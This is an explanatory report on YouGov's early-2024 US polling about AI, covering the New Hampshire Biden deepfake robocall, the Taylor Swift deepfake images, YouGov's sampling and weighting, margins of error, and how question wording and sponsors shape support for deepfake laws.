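# YouGov's US polling on AI, January to March 2024: deepfakes, the election, chatbot use and long-run risk

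## The events of early 2024 and how YouGov polls Americans

YouGov is a British company that polls people online. Between 14 and 21 March 2024, it ran four US surveys on artificial intelligence, each with a little over a thousand adult citizens. The questions ranged from politics and jobs to chatbots and the possible end of the human race. It was a presidential election year, and two incidents in January had made the word "deepfake" familiar. A deepfake is audio, an image or a video made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. In one incident, a robocall, which is an automated phone call that plays a message to many people, imitated President Biden's voice. The other was the spread of many fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift.

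### The Biden robocall

On the evening of Sunday 21 January, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of likely Democratic voters in the state received a call in what sounded like Biden's voice. The voice used one of his pet phrases, "What a bunch of malarkey", and told them to "save your vote for the November election". The advice made no sense, since people who vote in a primary can still vote in November. Biden's name was not on the ballot, but his supporters were running a write-in campaign. The caller ID showed the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former state party chair who was helping to run that campaign. Swenson and Weissert (2024), in *‘What a bunch of malarkey’*, quoted a 73-year-old Democrat who had believed the voice was Biden's and questioned only the message. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, told them that the recording was a relatively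 low-quality fake.

The state attorney general announced an investigation the next day. By 6 February his office had traced the calls to a Texas company, Life Corporation, and to the phone provider Lingo Telecom. The New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024) contains only one figure for the number of calls, a call-monitoring firm's estimate of 5,000 to 25,000.

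Later that month reporters identified the organiser as Steve Kramer, a political consultant. According to JURIST's *New Hampshire AI robocall imitating President Joe Biden*, he had worked for Dean Phillips, a congressman running against Biden in the primary. Phillips said he was disgusted and did not know Kramer. Most of the detail comes from the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcast services. The commissioners found that Kramer had written the script and sent it on the Saturday morning to an acquaintance, a New Orleans magician, who returned two versions of the audio the same day for $150. Kramer chose Sullivan's number because he thought people in New Hampshire would more readily answer a local call. By 7:12 on Sunday evening his contractor had placed 9,581 calls, though that figure does not show how many people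 listened or stayed at home.

On 8 February the FCC ruled that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act's existing limits on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" also cover AI-generated voices. AI robocalls remained legal under the same restrictions as any other recorded call, as lawyers at the firm Wiley pointed out in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), although many headlines said the agency had outlawed them. When the FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024, his formal offence was displaying a false caller ID number, which fell under a different statute, the Truth in Caller ID Act, as Inside Global Tech noted in *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024).

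The criminal case against Kramer failed. In May 2024 New Hampshire prosecutors charged him with 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate, one of each for each of 13 named voters (New Hampshire Department of Justice, *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls*, 2024). At his trial in June 2025 he admitted arranging the calls and said he had meant them as a warning about AI. His lawyers argued that the state's voter suppression law did not apply because the national party had not sanctioned the primary, making it only a straw poll (Ramer, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, 2025). They added that Biden was not a declared candidate and that the message never gave his name. The jury acquitted Kramer on 11 counts of each kind.

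Kramer lost a civil suit, however. The League of Women Voters and three voters had sued in March 2024, and in November 2025 a federal judge ordered him to pay each voter $7,500 and barred him from making similar calls nationwide. The League called the ruling a critical precedent, but it was a default judgment. Kramer never appeared to defend himself, so the ruling's weight in a contested case is uncertain. He told the Associated Press that he would not pay the voters (*Political Consultant Defies Court Order in Lawsuit Over AI Robocalls*, carried by First Amendment Watch), and he has also refused to pay the FCC. Lingo Telecom had settled with the FCC for $1 million.

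Almost all of this happened after YouGov began its March surveys. By then, people who had followed the news knew Kramer's name and his excuse, but no prosecutor had charged him.

### The Taylor Swift images

The images reached X, formerly Twitter, on Wednesday 24 January. They had reportedly started on the message board 4chan and in private Telegram channels, according to Popular Science's *AI-generated Taylor Swift porn deepfakes ran rampant on X*. One post drew more than 45 million views and 24,000 reposts in the roughly 17 hours before X removed it, according to The Verge's *Trolls have flooded X with graphic Taylor Swift AI fakes* (2024). NBC New York's *AI-generated nude images of Taylor Swift went viral on X* gives a lower figure of 27 million views in 19 hours. Both figures are several thousand times the number of calls that went out in New Hampshire.

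X suspended the account that had posted the images, but other users kept reposting them. Over the weekend the company blocked searches for Swift's name, and it lifted the block on Monday 29 January, as reported in the South China Morning Post's *X lifts ban on Taylor Swift searches*.

Some states had laws on sexual deepfakes at the time, but a lawyer interviewed for Scientific American's *Tougher AI Policies Could Protect Taylor Swift—And Everyone Else—From Deepfakes* (2024) knew of no federal law that dealt with them directly. A House bill to ban the sharing of such images had been pending since May 2023. After the Swift episode, senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue the people who make and spread such images. The Senate passed it in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

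The Take It Down Act did become law when President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. It made publishing intimate images of a person without their consent a federal crime, including AI-made images, and gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing them within 48 hours of a victim's request. Anyone who told a pollster in early 2024 that Congress should act on sexual deepfakes was asking for a law that did not yet exist.

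### How YouGov builds a survey

YouGov surveys people from a large opt-in online panel rather than calling random telephone numbers. Panel members sign up to take surveys and earn points for them. Anyone can join, which makes the panel cheap and quick to use but also means that its members are not a random sample of Americans. The rest of YouGov's method is an attempt to correct for this.

YouGov first draws a random sample of adult citizens from the 2019 American Community Survey, a very large household survey by the Census Bureau. The sample is stratified by gender, age, race, education, region and voter registration. YouGov never contacts these people, but uses them as a list of the kinds of people a good sample should contain. It then invites members of its own panel who resemble the people on the list, a method called sample matching. For example, if the list includes a 50-year-old white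 woman in the Midwest who has a college degree and is registered to vote, YouGov looks for a panel member much like her. Members who accept the invitation fill in the questionnaire online.

Some groups will still be underrepresented, so the last step is weighting. YouGov counts some respondents as more than one person and others as less than one until the sample matches the population on known traits. In March 2024 these were gender, age, race, education, voter registration, whether and for whom people voted in 2020, and party. For party, YouGov used each panel member's last answer before November 2022 and weighted the sample to its estimate of the split at that date, 33% Democratic and 31% Republican. Fixing the date keeps short-term shifts in party identification from changing the political make-up of the sample.

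In the first of the four surveys, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the weights ranged from 0.051 to 6.535, so the most heavily weighted respondent's answers counted about 128 times as much as the least heavily weighted respondent's.

YouGov's figures come from several kinds of poll, and the kind affects how they should be read. For the March surveys, YouGov's staff chose the subject, wrote the questions and published the results. YouGov also runs one-day questions, which are polls of usually no more than three questions that go to several thousand adults within a day. These are good for catching a reaction to the news, but respondents answer with little context. The Economist/YouGov poll is a weekly survey of around 1,500 adult citizens, mostly about politics, that occasionally includes a question about AI. In a commissioned poll, an outside client, such as a campaign group, a publication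 or a university team, pays for the poll and words the questions. YouGov supplies the same panel, but the client may want a particular answer and can often choose which results to release.

### What the margin of error covers

YouGov gives a margin of error of ±3.9 percentage points for its survey of 14–18 March. This figure is much narrower in scope than a general guarantee of accuracy, as the calculation shows.

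Start as if YouGov had drawn its 1,073 respondents purely at random. The usual 95% margin, for an answer that half the sample gives, is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,073) = 0.030, or 3.0 points.

Weighting makes this worse, because a sample that leans heavily on some of its members behaves like a smaller one. The standard correction depends on how much the weights vary. Their average is 1 and their published standard deviation is 0.855, so the margin grows by a factor of

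√(1 + 0.855²) = 1.32,

and 3.0 × 1.32 gives the published 3.9. Put another way, the 1,073 people carry about as much information as 620 people in a simple random sample.

The same calculation reproduces the published margins of error for the other three surveys. YouGov's *AI and Employment* (2024) has the widest margin, ±4.3, because its weights vary more (a standard deviation of 1.031), although its sample is almost the same size. The margin is ±3.8 for YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) and ±4.0 for YouGov's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024).

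Estimates for subgroups are much less precise. The first survey had 155 respondents under 30. If their weights vary about as much as everyone else's, their margin of error is roughly ±10 points. For the 112 under-30s in the employment survey, it is about ±13. Comparisons between groups are less certain still, because both figures have error. In the first survey, a gap between the under-30s and the 314 people aged 65 or over has to reach about 13 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and many of the age differences that make headlines are smaller than that.

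The margin of error covers only chance in who ended up in the sample, and it treats the panel as though YouGov had recruited it at random. If people who join survey panels differ from their neighbours in ways the weights do not capture, the margin does not reflect the resulting error, and a larger sample does not reduce it. This is a concern for polling on AI because someone who answers online surveys for points probably spends more time online than another person of the same age, education and vote, and may well have tried a chatbot sooner. YouGov's weighting does not correct for these differences.

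The margin also does not account for question wording or order. Order is hard to check from outside because each of the four surveys was part of a longer questionnaire, and YouGov left about 60 of its questions unpublished. One question allows a rough test. In all four surveys, YouGov asked whether AI's effects on society would be positive or negative, sometimes at the very start of the published questions and sometimes after several others. The negative share stayed between 41% and 47%, a spread that chance alone could produce. This is mildly reassuring about order, but it cannot reveal a bias that all four samples share.

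Research on opt-in panels in general has found problems with their accuracy. In *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023), Andrew Mercer and Arnold Lau of the Pew Research Center checked three opt-in samples and three samples from randomly recruited panels against 28 benchmarks, drawn largely from government data. The opt-in samples missed by 5.8 percentage points on average and the others by 2.6, and the opt-in errors were even larger among young and Hispanic adults. In an Economist/YouGov poll of December 2023, 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew put the question to its own randomly recruited panel. Pew's researchers blamed people who click through surveys carelessly or dishonestly, often while claiming to be young.

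YouGov responds that opt-in panels vary in quality and that its own is among the best. It can cite an earlier Pew study by Courtney Kennedy and colleagues. *Evaluating Online Nonprobability Surveys* (2016) compared nine opt-in samples and found that one did consistently better than the rest, apparently because of more elaborate matching and weighting. YouGov later identified that sample as its own. Pew's randomly recruited panel did not clearly beat the opt-in samples.

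Both findings can be true, because YouGov's adjustments seem to work fairly well for the whole adult population on questions where answers vary with age, education and politics. They work less well for small groups of young people, or for rare and surprising answers, where a handful of careless respondents can make up much of the total. A result such as "about half of Americans are concerned" therefore deserves more trust than one such as "one in seven under-30s has done something unusual".

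The four March surveys were as follows.

| Dates (2024) | People | Margin | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–18 March | 1,073 | ±3.9 | General views of AI: effects on society and politics, trust, regulation, human extinction |
| 15–18 March | 1,066 | ±4.3 | AI and employment, and what people use AI tools for |
| 18–21 March | 1,145 | ±3.8 | What AI will do well in ten years, and whether people can tell AI-made material from real |
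| 19–21 March | 1,043 | ±4.0 | Regulation of technology, and which uses of AI are morally acceptable |

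## Polls taken soon after the robocall and the Swift images

Several organisations polled Americans about the robocall and the Swift images within days or weeks. YouGov seems not to have polled on them then, or at least not to have published the results. This limits what its March surveys can show, because there is no YouGov question from January or February to compare them with.

### What YouGov asked in January and February

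YouGov was polling throughout both events. Its weekly poll of 21–23 January ran from the day of the robocall to the day of the primary. In it, The Economist/YouGov (2024) asked 1,664 adult citizens about topics including Ukraine, airstrikes in Yemen, asylum and third parties. None of questions 19 to 78 mentions AI or the call. A week earlier, The Economist/YouGov (2024) had asked how important 15 issues were, including inflation and criminal justice reform, but AI was not among them.

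The commissioned polls don't help either. YouGov surveyed 1,594 adults for Yahoo News' *Yahoo! News Survey* (2024) from 25 to 29 January, while X was struggling to contain the Swift images. The first 57 questions cover Biden's age, Trump's indictments, the Capitol attack and Gaza, but not AI. YouGov also polled 600 likely Republican primary voters in New Hampshire for the University of Massachusetts Lowell. That poll, reported in Cluverius's *Survey of New Hampshire Likely Republican Primary Voters* (2024), closed on 16 January, five days before the calls went out.

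YouGov's *Taylor Swift and Travis Kelce* (2024), the survey most likely to include a question about the fake images, has none among its 23 published questions. YouGov surveyed 1,000 adult citizens from 30 January to 1 February, starting the day after X lifted its block on searches for Swift's name. The published questions cover her romance with the football player Travis Kelce, the Super Bowl and her possible political endorsements. More people preferred her to stay out of politics (48%) than to endorse candidates (21%), and 66% said her endorsement would make no difference to their vote. YouGov lists another 71 questions as "not reported". Some of those could have been about the images, but YouGov often puts several unrelated subjects in one questionnaire, so the number alone is not evidence of a withheld result.

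YouGov publishes many one-day questions, so one on either event may exist, but none from these two months has been found.

### Polls by advocacy groups

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that Daniel Colson founded to push for government oversight of AI, polled first. It describes its core mission as demonstrating that the public "has valid concerns about the future of AI". AIPI's *Poll* of 26–27 January surveyed 975 voters online, two days after the images reached X, with a margin of error of ±4.4 points. It found that 84% supported a law against non-consensual deepfake pornography and 86% supported requiring companies to restrict their models so that nobody could use them to produce it. It also found that 91% wanted legal liability for individuals who make such images, and 87% wanted it for the companies behind the models.

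AIPI's summary of these results does not give the full wording of the questions or name a polling firm. A methods note that AIPI (2025) attached to a later poll mentions only "web panels". The summary also reports a 4:1 margin for outlawing the creation of AI-generated pornography. This cannot be the same result as the 84%, because 84% in favour and at most 16% against would give a margin above 5:1. Perhaps the 4:1 figure comes from a question about all AI pornography, including the consensual kind.

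In the same poll, 84% said the Swift images had increased their concern about AI. This is weaker evidence of a shift in opinion than it looks, because people who were already worried would probably also say that a shocking new case had made them more so. Measuring the change would require asking the same question before and after the event.

AIPI polled again on 12 February, four days after the FCC's ruling on AI voices in robocalls, surveying 1,103 voters with a margin of error of ±4.6 points. AIPI's *Poll* begins with the claim that more than 80% would hold ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, liable for the Biden robocall, but the detailed results show 66% in favor and 14% against. The higher figure seems to come from a broader question, on which 84% would hold companies liable if their models generate fake political content, and 4% would not. In addition, 75% would hold developers liable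 for scams and deceptive political tactics, and 70% supported legislation on liability for political deepfakes, while 13% opposed it. Support for these similar proposals ranged from 66% to 84% among the same respondents, and was lowest when the question named a specific company.

The poll also found that 81% approved of the FCC's vote "to make the use of AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal". The ruling had not outlawed AI robocalls, so people were approving something stronger than what the agency did. Most respondents (75%) thought using deepfakes to influence elections should be illegal, with almost no difference between Democrats (77%) and Republicans (74%).

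Data for Progress, a progressive polling and research group, ran two web-panel surveys of likely voters, both with reported margins of error of ±3 percentage points. The first had 1,231 respondents and ran from 31 January to 1 February. The second, run jointly with Accountable Tech, which campaigns for tighter rules on technology companies, had 1,225 respondents and ran from 2 to 5 February.

Seven Letter's *Artificial Intelligence Public Polling* (2024), a set of slides from a public affairs firm, gives the wording of the second survey's questions. After a short definition, the survey asked "How concerned or not concerned are you" about deepfakes that show candidates or other politicians around the November vote. In response, 47% said they were very concerned, 33% somewhat, 15% only a little and 5% not at all. The survey then asked whether people's views were closer to a statement that AI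 developers should have to label "AI-generated content that is used to influence an election" or one that they should not. The first statement was chosen by 83% and the second by 10%. Offering both sides as statements is fairer than asking people whether they agree with one, but the question gave no indication of what labelling might cost or who would enforce it.

The earlier survey covered proposed laws. Fairclough and Blank report in *Voters Overwhelmingly Believe in Regulating Deepfakes and the Use of Artificial Intelligence* that at least 80% each of Democrats, independents and Republicans supported requiring creators of deepfakes to disclose that the media are fake. At least 85% of each group supported the DEFIANCE Act, the Senate bill on sexual deepfakes.

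Opinion was already lopsided before the two January events. A University of Chicago and AP-NORC survey, described in *Poll finds bipartisan concern about use of AI in 2024 elections* (2023), found that both parties expected AI to do more harm than good in the campaign, even though 54% of adults had not read or heard much about AI. The magazine Sports Illustrated had used AI-generated articles and reporter profiles, and in AIPI's *Poll* of 13 December 2023, 80% wanted the practice to be illegal. That was a higher share than wanted to outlaw election deepfakes in AIPI's February poll. Only 65% in the December poll supported the milder step of making companies disclose and watermark AI content. People who want to ban something would normally accept a label on it too, so some of the 80% were probably expressing disapproval of the magazine more than a view about the law.

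### Support after hearing both sides

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tested whether support lasts once people hear objections. In its survey, Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024) briefed 3,610 registered voters on AI, then presented arguments for and against each proposal before asking for their opinion. Experts on each side of the debate had reviewed the text. The survey ran from 16 to 23 February, with a sample drawn from Precision Sample's opt-in panels.

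Each deepfake proposal went to two of three random groups, so about 2,400 people judged each one. The full questionnaire, the Program for Public Consultation's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), gives these results:

- 83% favoured a compulsory label on any publicly distributed deepfake, with an exception for entertainment if the person shown has consented.
- 84% favoured banning deepfakes from campaign advertisements.
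- 86% favoured making it illegal to distribute a sexual deepfake without the person's consent.

One argument against labels cited the First Amendment, the need for a new bureaucracy and the danger that people would take any unlabelled fake for real. Of those who read it, 53% found it at least somewhat convincing. Since 83% of the same people then voted for labels, at least 36% must have found the objection convincing and backed the proposal anyway. Fewer people were convinced by the objections to the other two proposals. About 44% accepted that defamation law already covers fake campaign videos, and 41% accepted a free-speech argument against the ban on sexual deepfakes.

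Some of the 53% may simply agree with whatever is on the screen. Nearly 90% of respondents also found the first argument in favour of labels convincing, so at least 42% agreed with arguments on both sides. But a habit of agreeing would not produce the differences between proposals that appeared among the same respondents. Republicans were 12 points less favourable than Democrats to government testing of AI programs before release, and 14 points less favourable to making companies disclose how they trained those programs, while the party gap on the three deepfake proposals was about 2 points.

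### How the wording and the answer options move the figures

On 19 September 2024 YouGov asked 3,338 US adults about similar proposals in a one-day poll with no outside client, and found much smaller majorities. YouGov (2024) asked about a ban on "knowingly sharing deceptive election‑related AI-generated audio, video, and images" in the months before and after an election. If the published figures are in YouGov's usual order, 57% supported this, 20% opposed it and 23% were not sure. Labels on deceptive AI content in political advertisements had 62% support. Support was highest, at 65%, for requiring popular websites to remove or label deceptive election content within three days of a complaint.

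Much of the difference from the February polls comes from respondents who took no side. The last column of the table excludes them.

| Poll (2024) | Proposal | For | Against | Neither | For, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven Letter (Data for Progress), February | AI companies must label content used to influence an election | 83% | 10% | 7% | 89% |
| Program for Public Consultation, February | Label on any public deepfake | 83% | 16% | under 1% | 84% |
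| YouGov, September | Label on deceptive AI content in political ads | 62% | 17% | 20% | 78% |
| Program for Public Consultation, February | No deepfakes in campaign ads | 84% | 16% | under 1% | 84% |
| YouGov, September | No knowing sharing of deceptive election deepfakes | 57% | 20% | 23% | 74% |

When unsure respondents are left out, the gap between the Maryland survey and YouGov shrinks from 21 points to 5 or 6 on labels, and from 27 to about 10 on bans. Opposition hardly differs between the two surveys. The higher figures are not necessarily right, because leaving out the unsure assumes that they would divide like everyone else if pressed, and people who have never thought about a subject may not. It is fairer to say that roughly a fifth of adults had no view on these laws in September, and that most of them become supporters in polls that brief people first or give them little chance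 to say "not sure".

Other differences are harder to remove. YouGov questioned all adults, while the February polls questioned registered or likely voters, who tend to follow politics more closely and so have more opinions to give. The polls were also seven months apart. The proposals put the burden on AI companies in one poll, campaigns in another, and anybody who shares a clip in a third. AIPI's liability questions have no counterpart in YouGov's September set, and ranking the two sets on one scale would be a mistake.

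The clearest evidence on wording comes from a single poll. Tech Policy Press, a publication on technology and democracy, commissioned YouGov to survey 1,136 registered voters from 11 to 13 September 2024. Williams (2024), in *Poll*, reported that 77% of those asked about "nonconsensual AI-generated intimate imagery" would require social media platforms to remove it immediately once someone reports it. Among those asked about "sexually explicit digital forgeries" instead, 87% said yes. If each version went to half the sample, chance could explain a gap of perhaps 6 points after allowing for weighting, so the 10-point difference is probably real. Almost all of it came from unsure respondents, who made up 19% of the first group and 9% of the second, while about 5% of each group said no. The second phrase is plainer, which seems to have helped people understand the question.

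The proposed remedy also matters. Only 56% said that people who create or share such imagery should face "criminal penalties", while 15% said they should not and nearly a third were unsure. Support was far higher in AIPI's January poll (84%) and the Maryland survey (86%), but neither is a close match. A law can make something illegal without sending anyone to prison, the Maryland proposal covered distribution and exempted images kept for personal use, and the Tech Policy Press question used the phrase that had already confused some people. The 56% could reflect reluctance to punish or unfamiliar language. A British result makes the second explanation more plausible. YouGov (2025) asked 5,093 adults in Great Britain about making it a criminal offence to create sexually explicit "deepfake" images of somebody without their consent, and 83% were in favour, most of them strongly. This result is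 only suggestive, because views on free speech differ there.

### Whether the support is real

Sponsors seem to affect these figures, mainly through the questions they choose and the number they put first. AIPI's release on ElevenLabs is the clearest example. There is no good way to measure the sponsor's effect on its own, because no two of these organisations asked the same question of the same kind of sample in the same week.

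Still, the majorities are difficult to explain away. They recur in polls by an AI-safety group, a progressive group and a university, and in YouGov's own questions, which no client commissioned. No poll that reported opposition to labels or bans on election deepfakes found more than 20% opposed. Support also held up when respondents were deliberately given arguments meant to change their minds. Respondents did not back every AI proposal as strongly, however. In the same Data for Progress survey, at least 85% of each party supported the DEFIANCE Act, while 57% of respondents favoured hiring more AI specialists across the federal government and 28% opposed it.

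The polls are much weaker evidence of how strongly people care. None of the pollsters asked people what they would give up for these laws, or whether a candidate's position on them would change their vote. AIPI conceded in both releases that AI was less salient to voters than other political issues, though it had good reason to think otherwise. YouGov, Data for Progress and the University of Maryland also all drew their samples from online panels, so any bias such panels share would affect all three sets of results.

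## What the March surveys found on deepfakes and politics

The winter polls mostly asked voters which laws they would support. In March YouGov instead asked what AI had done to politics so far, whether people thought they could recognise a fake, and which uses of AI they considered wrong. None of the published questions on these subjects named the Biden robocall or the Swift images.

### Politics compared with other fields

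In the survey of 14–18 March, YouGov asked whether AI "has had more of a positive or negative effect" on each of ten sectors. Respondents rated its effect on politics worst, with 50% calling it negative, including 31% who chose "very negative", and 14% calling it positive. Media came next, with 45% negative and 23% positive. Opinion on education and entertainment was evenly split. For health care and manufacturing, 40% saw a positive effect and less than a quarter saw a negative one.

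It is less clear why respondents rated AI's effect on politics negatively. The question was about effects that had already happened, and the campaign's best-known AI incident so far was a phone call to voters in one small state. Some respondents were probably thinking of that call. Others may have been thinking of social media feeds, which also use AI, or may view anything connected with politics negatively. A matching question about the internet's effect on politics would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but YouGov published none.

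The table shows the main election-related answers from three of the March surveys.

| Answer | All | Dem. | Ind. | Rep. | Under 30 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has had a negative effect on politics | 50% | 46% | 50% | 55% | 23% | 68% |
| AI has had a negative effect on media | 45% | 39% | 46% | 47% | 21% | 58% |
| Could always or usually tell a real voice from an AI one | 33% | 31% | 36% | 32% | 57% | 20% |
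| The same for photos | 30% | 30% | 34% | 27% | 54% | 18% |
| The same for video | 28% | 25% | 32% | 25% | 44% | 15% |
| Impersonating a voice or appearance is never acceptable | 69% | 68% | 68% | 72% | 53% | 84% |
| Deepfakes in journalism are never acceptable | 69% | 71% | 68% | 67% | 55% | 82% |
| Persuasive political propaganda is never acceptable | 59% | 58% | 60% | 59% | 45% | 77% |
| Congress should regulate microtargeted political ads | 61% | 72% | 55% | 55% | 68% | 62% |

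Each party group has roughly 300 to 400 people, so a gap between Democrats and Republicans has to be about 10 points before it is unlikely to be due to chance. Only the gap in the last row is that large. The differences by age are much larger. On politics, the oldest group was 45 points more negative than the youngest, and among under-30s slightly more people saw a positive effect (27%) than a negative one (23%).

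### Confidence in spotting fakes

On 18–21 March YouGov asked people how often they thought they could tell a real person's voice from one created by AI, and asked the same about photos, video, music and text. A third (33%) answered "always" or "usually" for voices, 30% for photos and 28% for video. About as many chose "sometimes", and roughly a fifth chose "rarely" or "never".

These answers measure confidence rather than skill, because respondents did not have to judge any pictures or recordings. People tend to do badly when they are tested. Yan, Morrow and colleagues (2025), in *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation*, cite a 2022 experiment by Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid as evidence that ordinary users often cannot tell AI-made content from the real thing. Participants sorted photographs of real faces from AI-made ones and got 48% right, slightly worse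 than guessing. In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (2025), Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Farid found that listeners recognised an AI voice as AI about 60% of the time. When listeners compared a clone with a recording of the person it copied, they thought both were the same speaker about 80% of the time.

Laboratory tests leave out context, which can help people avoid being deceived. The New Hampshire Democrat who took the robocall for Biden's real voice still doubted the message. A voter can mistake a fake voice for a real one without believing what it says, at least when the deception is as clumsy as that robocall.

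Young adults were by far the most confident, with 27% of under-30s saying they could "always" tell a fake voice from a real one, against 6% of people aged 65 or over. Some of this gap may come from careless answers, which are a problem among young respondents in opt-in panels. "Always" comes first in the published list of answers, so people who click the first option would inflate it. The next survey offers a rough check, because it asked respondents to judge 20 uses of AI and listed "always morally acceptable" first each time. Anyone who clicked the first option throughout would be counted in all 20 results, and the lowest result among under-30s was 9%, so at most 9% of them did this. If the two samples are alike, this kind of careless clicking explains only a small part of the age gap in confidence. Most of the gap seems genuine, though this doesn't show that the confidence is justified.

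People can appear much less confident when a poll offers different answer options. In a poll of 19–21 April, the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2024) at Elon University found that between 45% and 52% of adults were not confident they could detect faked photos, video or audio, more than double the share who told YouGov they could "rarely" or "never" do it. YouGov's "sometimes" option probably explains much of the difference, since someone who expects to spot fakes sometimes could reasonably say they were not confident.

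### Which uses people consider wrong

In its survey of 19–21 March, YouGov asked about 20 uses of AI, ranging from writing an email to a colleague to genetically engineering embryos. It found that 69% considered it "never morally acceptable" to use AI to impersonate another person's voice or appearance, and 69% said the same of deepfakes in journalism. These were the most widely rejected uses, followed by deciding college admissions (60%) and persuasive political propaganda (59%).

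The question about propaganda did not specify that it was false. Persuasive propaganda could be accurate, and might include a campaign speech drafted by a chatbot. Still, "propaganda" is a negative word, so it is a little surprising that 26% found it always or sometimes acceptable. The 19% who accepted impersonation may have been thinking of satire, films or people who had given permission. YouGov did not ask about a case like the robocall, in which the imitation was secret and meant to keep people from voting. More people would presumably have objected to that.

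Answers to all of these questions were almost the same across parties, and that seems to have lasted. In January 2026, 63% of adult citizens in YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) opposed letting publicly available AI tools generate realistic images of public figures, including 65% of Democrats and 67% of Republicans. The question wording differs too much from the March 2024 surveys to show a trend in overall opposition.

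YouGov asked whether Congress should regulate microtargeting, the use of personal data to aim different political advertisements at narrow groups of voters, and found 61% in favour and 15% against. Support was 72% among Democrats and 55% among Republicans. A quarter of respondents were not sure, the highest figure for any of the ten technology policies in that question, probably because the question did not explain the term. The question did not mention AI either, so the result reflects opinion on political advertising and data more than opinion on deepfakes.

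### The Polarization Research Lab's survey

The Polarization Research Lab, a group of political scientists at Dartmouth, Stanford and the University of Pennsylvania, used YouGov's panel for a larger survey in the same month. Each of its weekly polls reached about 1,000 panel members, who could take part again after three weeks (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2024, *Did the 2024 Election Change American Attitudes About Democracy?*). The lab weighted the results to national demographic targets. Its March report on AI covers more than 2,900 respondents, or about three weeks of polling. If the weights vary as much as in YouGov's own surveys, the margin of error is about ±2.4 points.

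The Polarization Research Lab's *Path to 2024* (2024) reported that 49.8% of respondents expected AI to have negative consequences for the safety of elections, and 50.1% expected it to make elections less civil. Dartmouth's *Americans Think AI Will Harm Privacy and Elections* (2024) reported that only 20% thought AI would make elections better. Privacy was the most common worry, at 65.1%, and about as many respondents worried about jobs (49.6%) as about elections.

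The lab described the party differences as small and gave no figures for them. Republicans were more concerned than Democrats about elections, privacy and national security. Democrats also worried about elections and privacy but were divided on national security. Dartmouth's summary listed Republicans as the most worried, but the Polarization Research Lab's described independents as more pessimistic in all three areas. Younger and non-white respondents worried less on average. YouGov's sector question showed a similar racial difference, with 55% of white respondents seeing a negative effect on politics, compared with 40% of Black and 35% of Hispanic respondents.

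In response to two different sets of questions, about half of respondents were pessimistic about AI in politics. Both samples came from the same panel, so the second result is weaker confirmation of the first than a result from a separate panel would be.

### Whether the January events changed opinion

Americans were already worried about deepfakes before the January robocall. In the last week of August 2023, YouGov asked how concerned people were about 15 possible uses of AI. The spread of misleading video and audio deepfakes ranked first, with 60% "very concerned", and political propaganda ranked second, with 55%. YouGov did not publish a repeat of this question in March, so the results cannot show whether concern changed.

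Answers to the morality question can be compared directly with those in YouGov's *AI Technologies* (2023), a survey of 14–20 August that asked about the same 20 uses in the same words. Each respondent in the August survey saw only ten of the uses, chosen at random, so there are about 500 answers per use. The table gives the share who answered "never morally acceptable".

| Use of AI | August 2023 | March 2024 | Change |
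|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonating a voice or appearance | 59% | 69% | +10 |
| Deepfakes in journalism | 63% | 69% | +6 |
| Persuasive political propaganda | 57% | 59% | +2 |
| Predicting who will commit crimes | 43% | 49% | +6 |
| Deciding college admissions | 54% | 60% | +6 |
| Average of all 17 uses other than the first three | 34% | 37% | +3 |

Disapproval of impersonation rose more than disapproval of anything else, as one would expect if the robocall and the Swift images had influenced opinion. The rise was also larger than the roughly 6 points that chance could produce.

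But disapproval rose for most of the other uses too, by 3 points on average. Subtracting that average leaves a rise of about 7 points for impersonation, which is barely outside the range of chance. It is also the largest of 20 changes, and with that many, at least one was bound to look large. Fewer people were unsure in March as well. Among those who took a side, the share who rejected impersonation rose from 73% to 78%, while the share who rejected predicting crimes rose from 53% to 60%, an increase that no January scandal explains.

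The two surveys also differed in design. In March everyone judged all 20 uses, after answering questions about harmful content, children's safety and technology companies, which may have made them judge more strictly. The surveys were seven months apart, so something other than the events of January could have caused even a solid change. It is plausible that those events had a modest effect on views of impersonation, but there is no sign that they affected views of political propaganda.

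### Television news and worry about AI

If most of the worry came before the incidents, something else must have caused it. News coverage is an obvious candidate, which Yan and colleagues tested in a study for the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. The polling firm Dynata surveyed 1,000 adult citizens for the study from 15 to 29 August 2023, using quotas to match the population. In that survey, 44.6% of respondents said they were "very" concerned that AI could be used to spread misinformation in the 2024 presidential election, and 38.8% said they were "somewhat" concerned.

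The researchers then looked at how concerned people differed from everyone else, holding age, education and technical background constant. Experience with tools such as ChatGPT or the image generator DALL-E made no measurable difference. Each step up a seven-step scale of how often people followed AI news went with 28% higher odds of concern. People who got AI news from television had 47% higher odds of concern than people who did not, and the link was strongest among those aged 65 and over. The difference in the share of people concerned is smaller than the 47% figure might suggest. If 80% of people who don't get AI news from television are concerned, 47% higher odds means about 85% of those who do are concerned.

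The data provide little evidence that television differs from newspapers. The estimate for print (43% higher odds) was almost as large as the one for television, though it was not statistically significant. Yan and colleagues also counted people who answered "don't know" as not concerned, so some of the apparent effect of news may arise because people who follow it are more likely to have an opinion.

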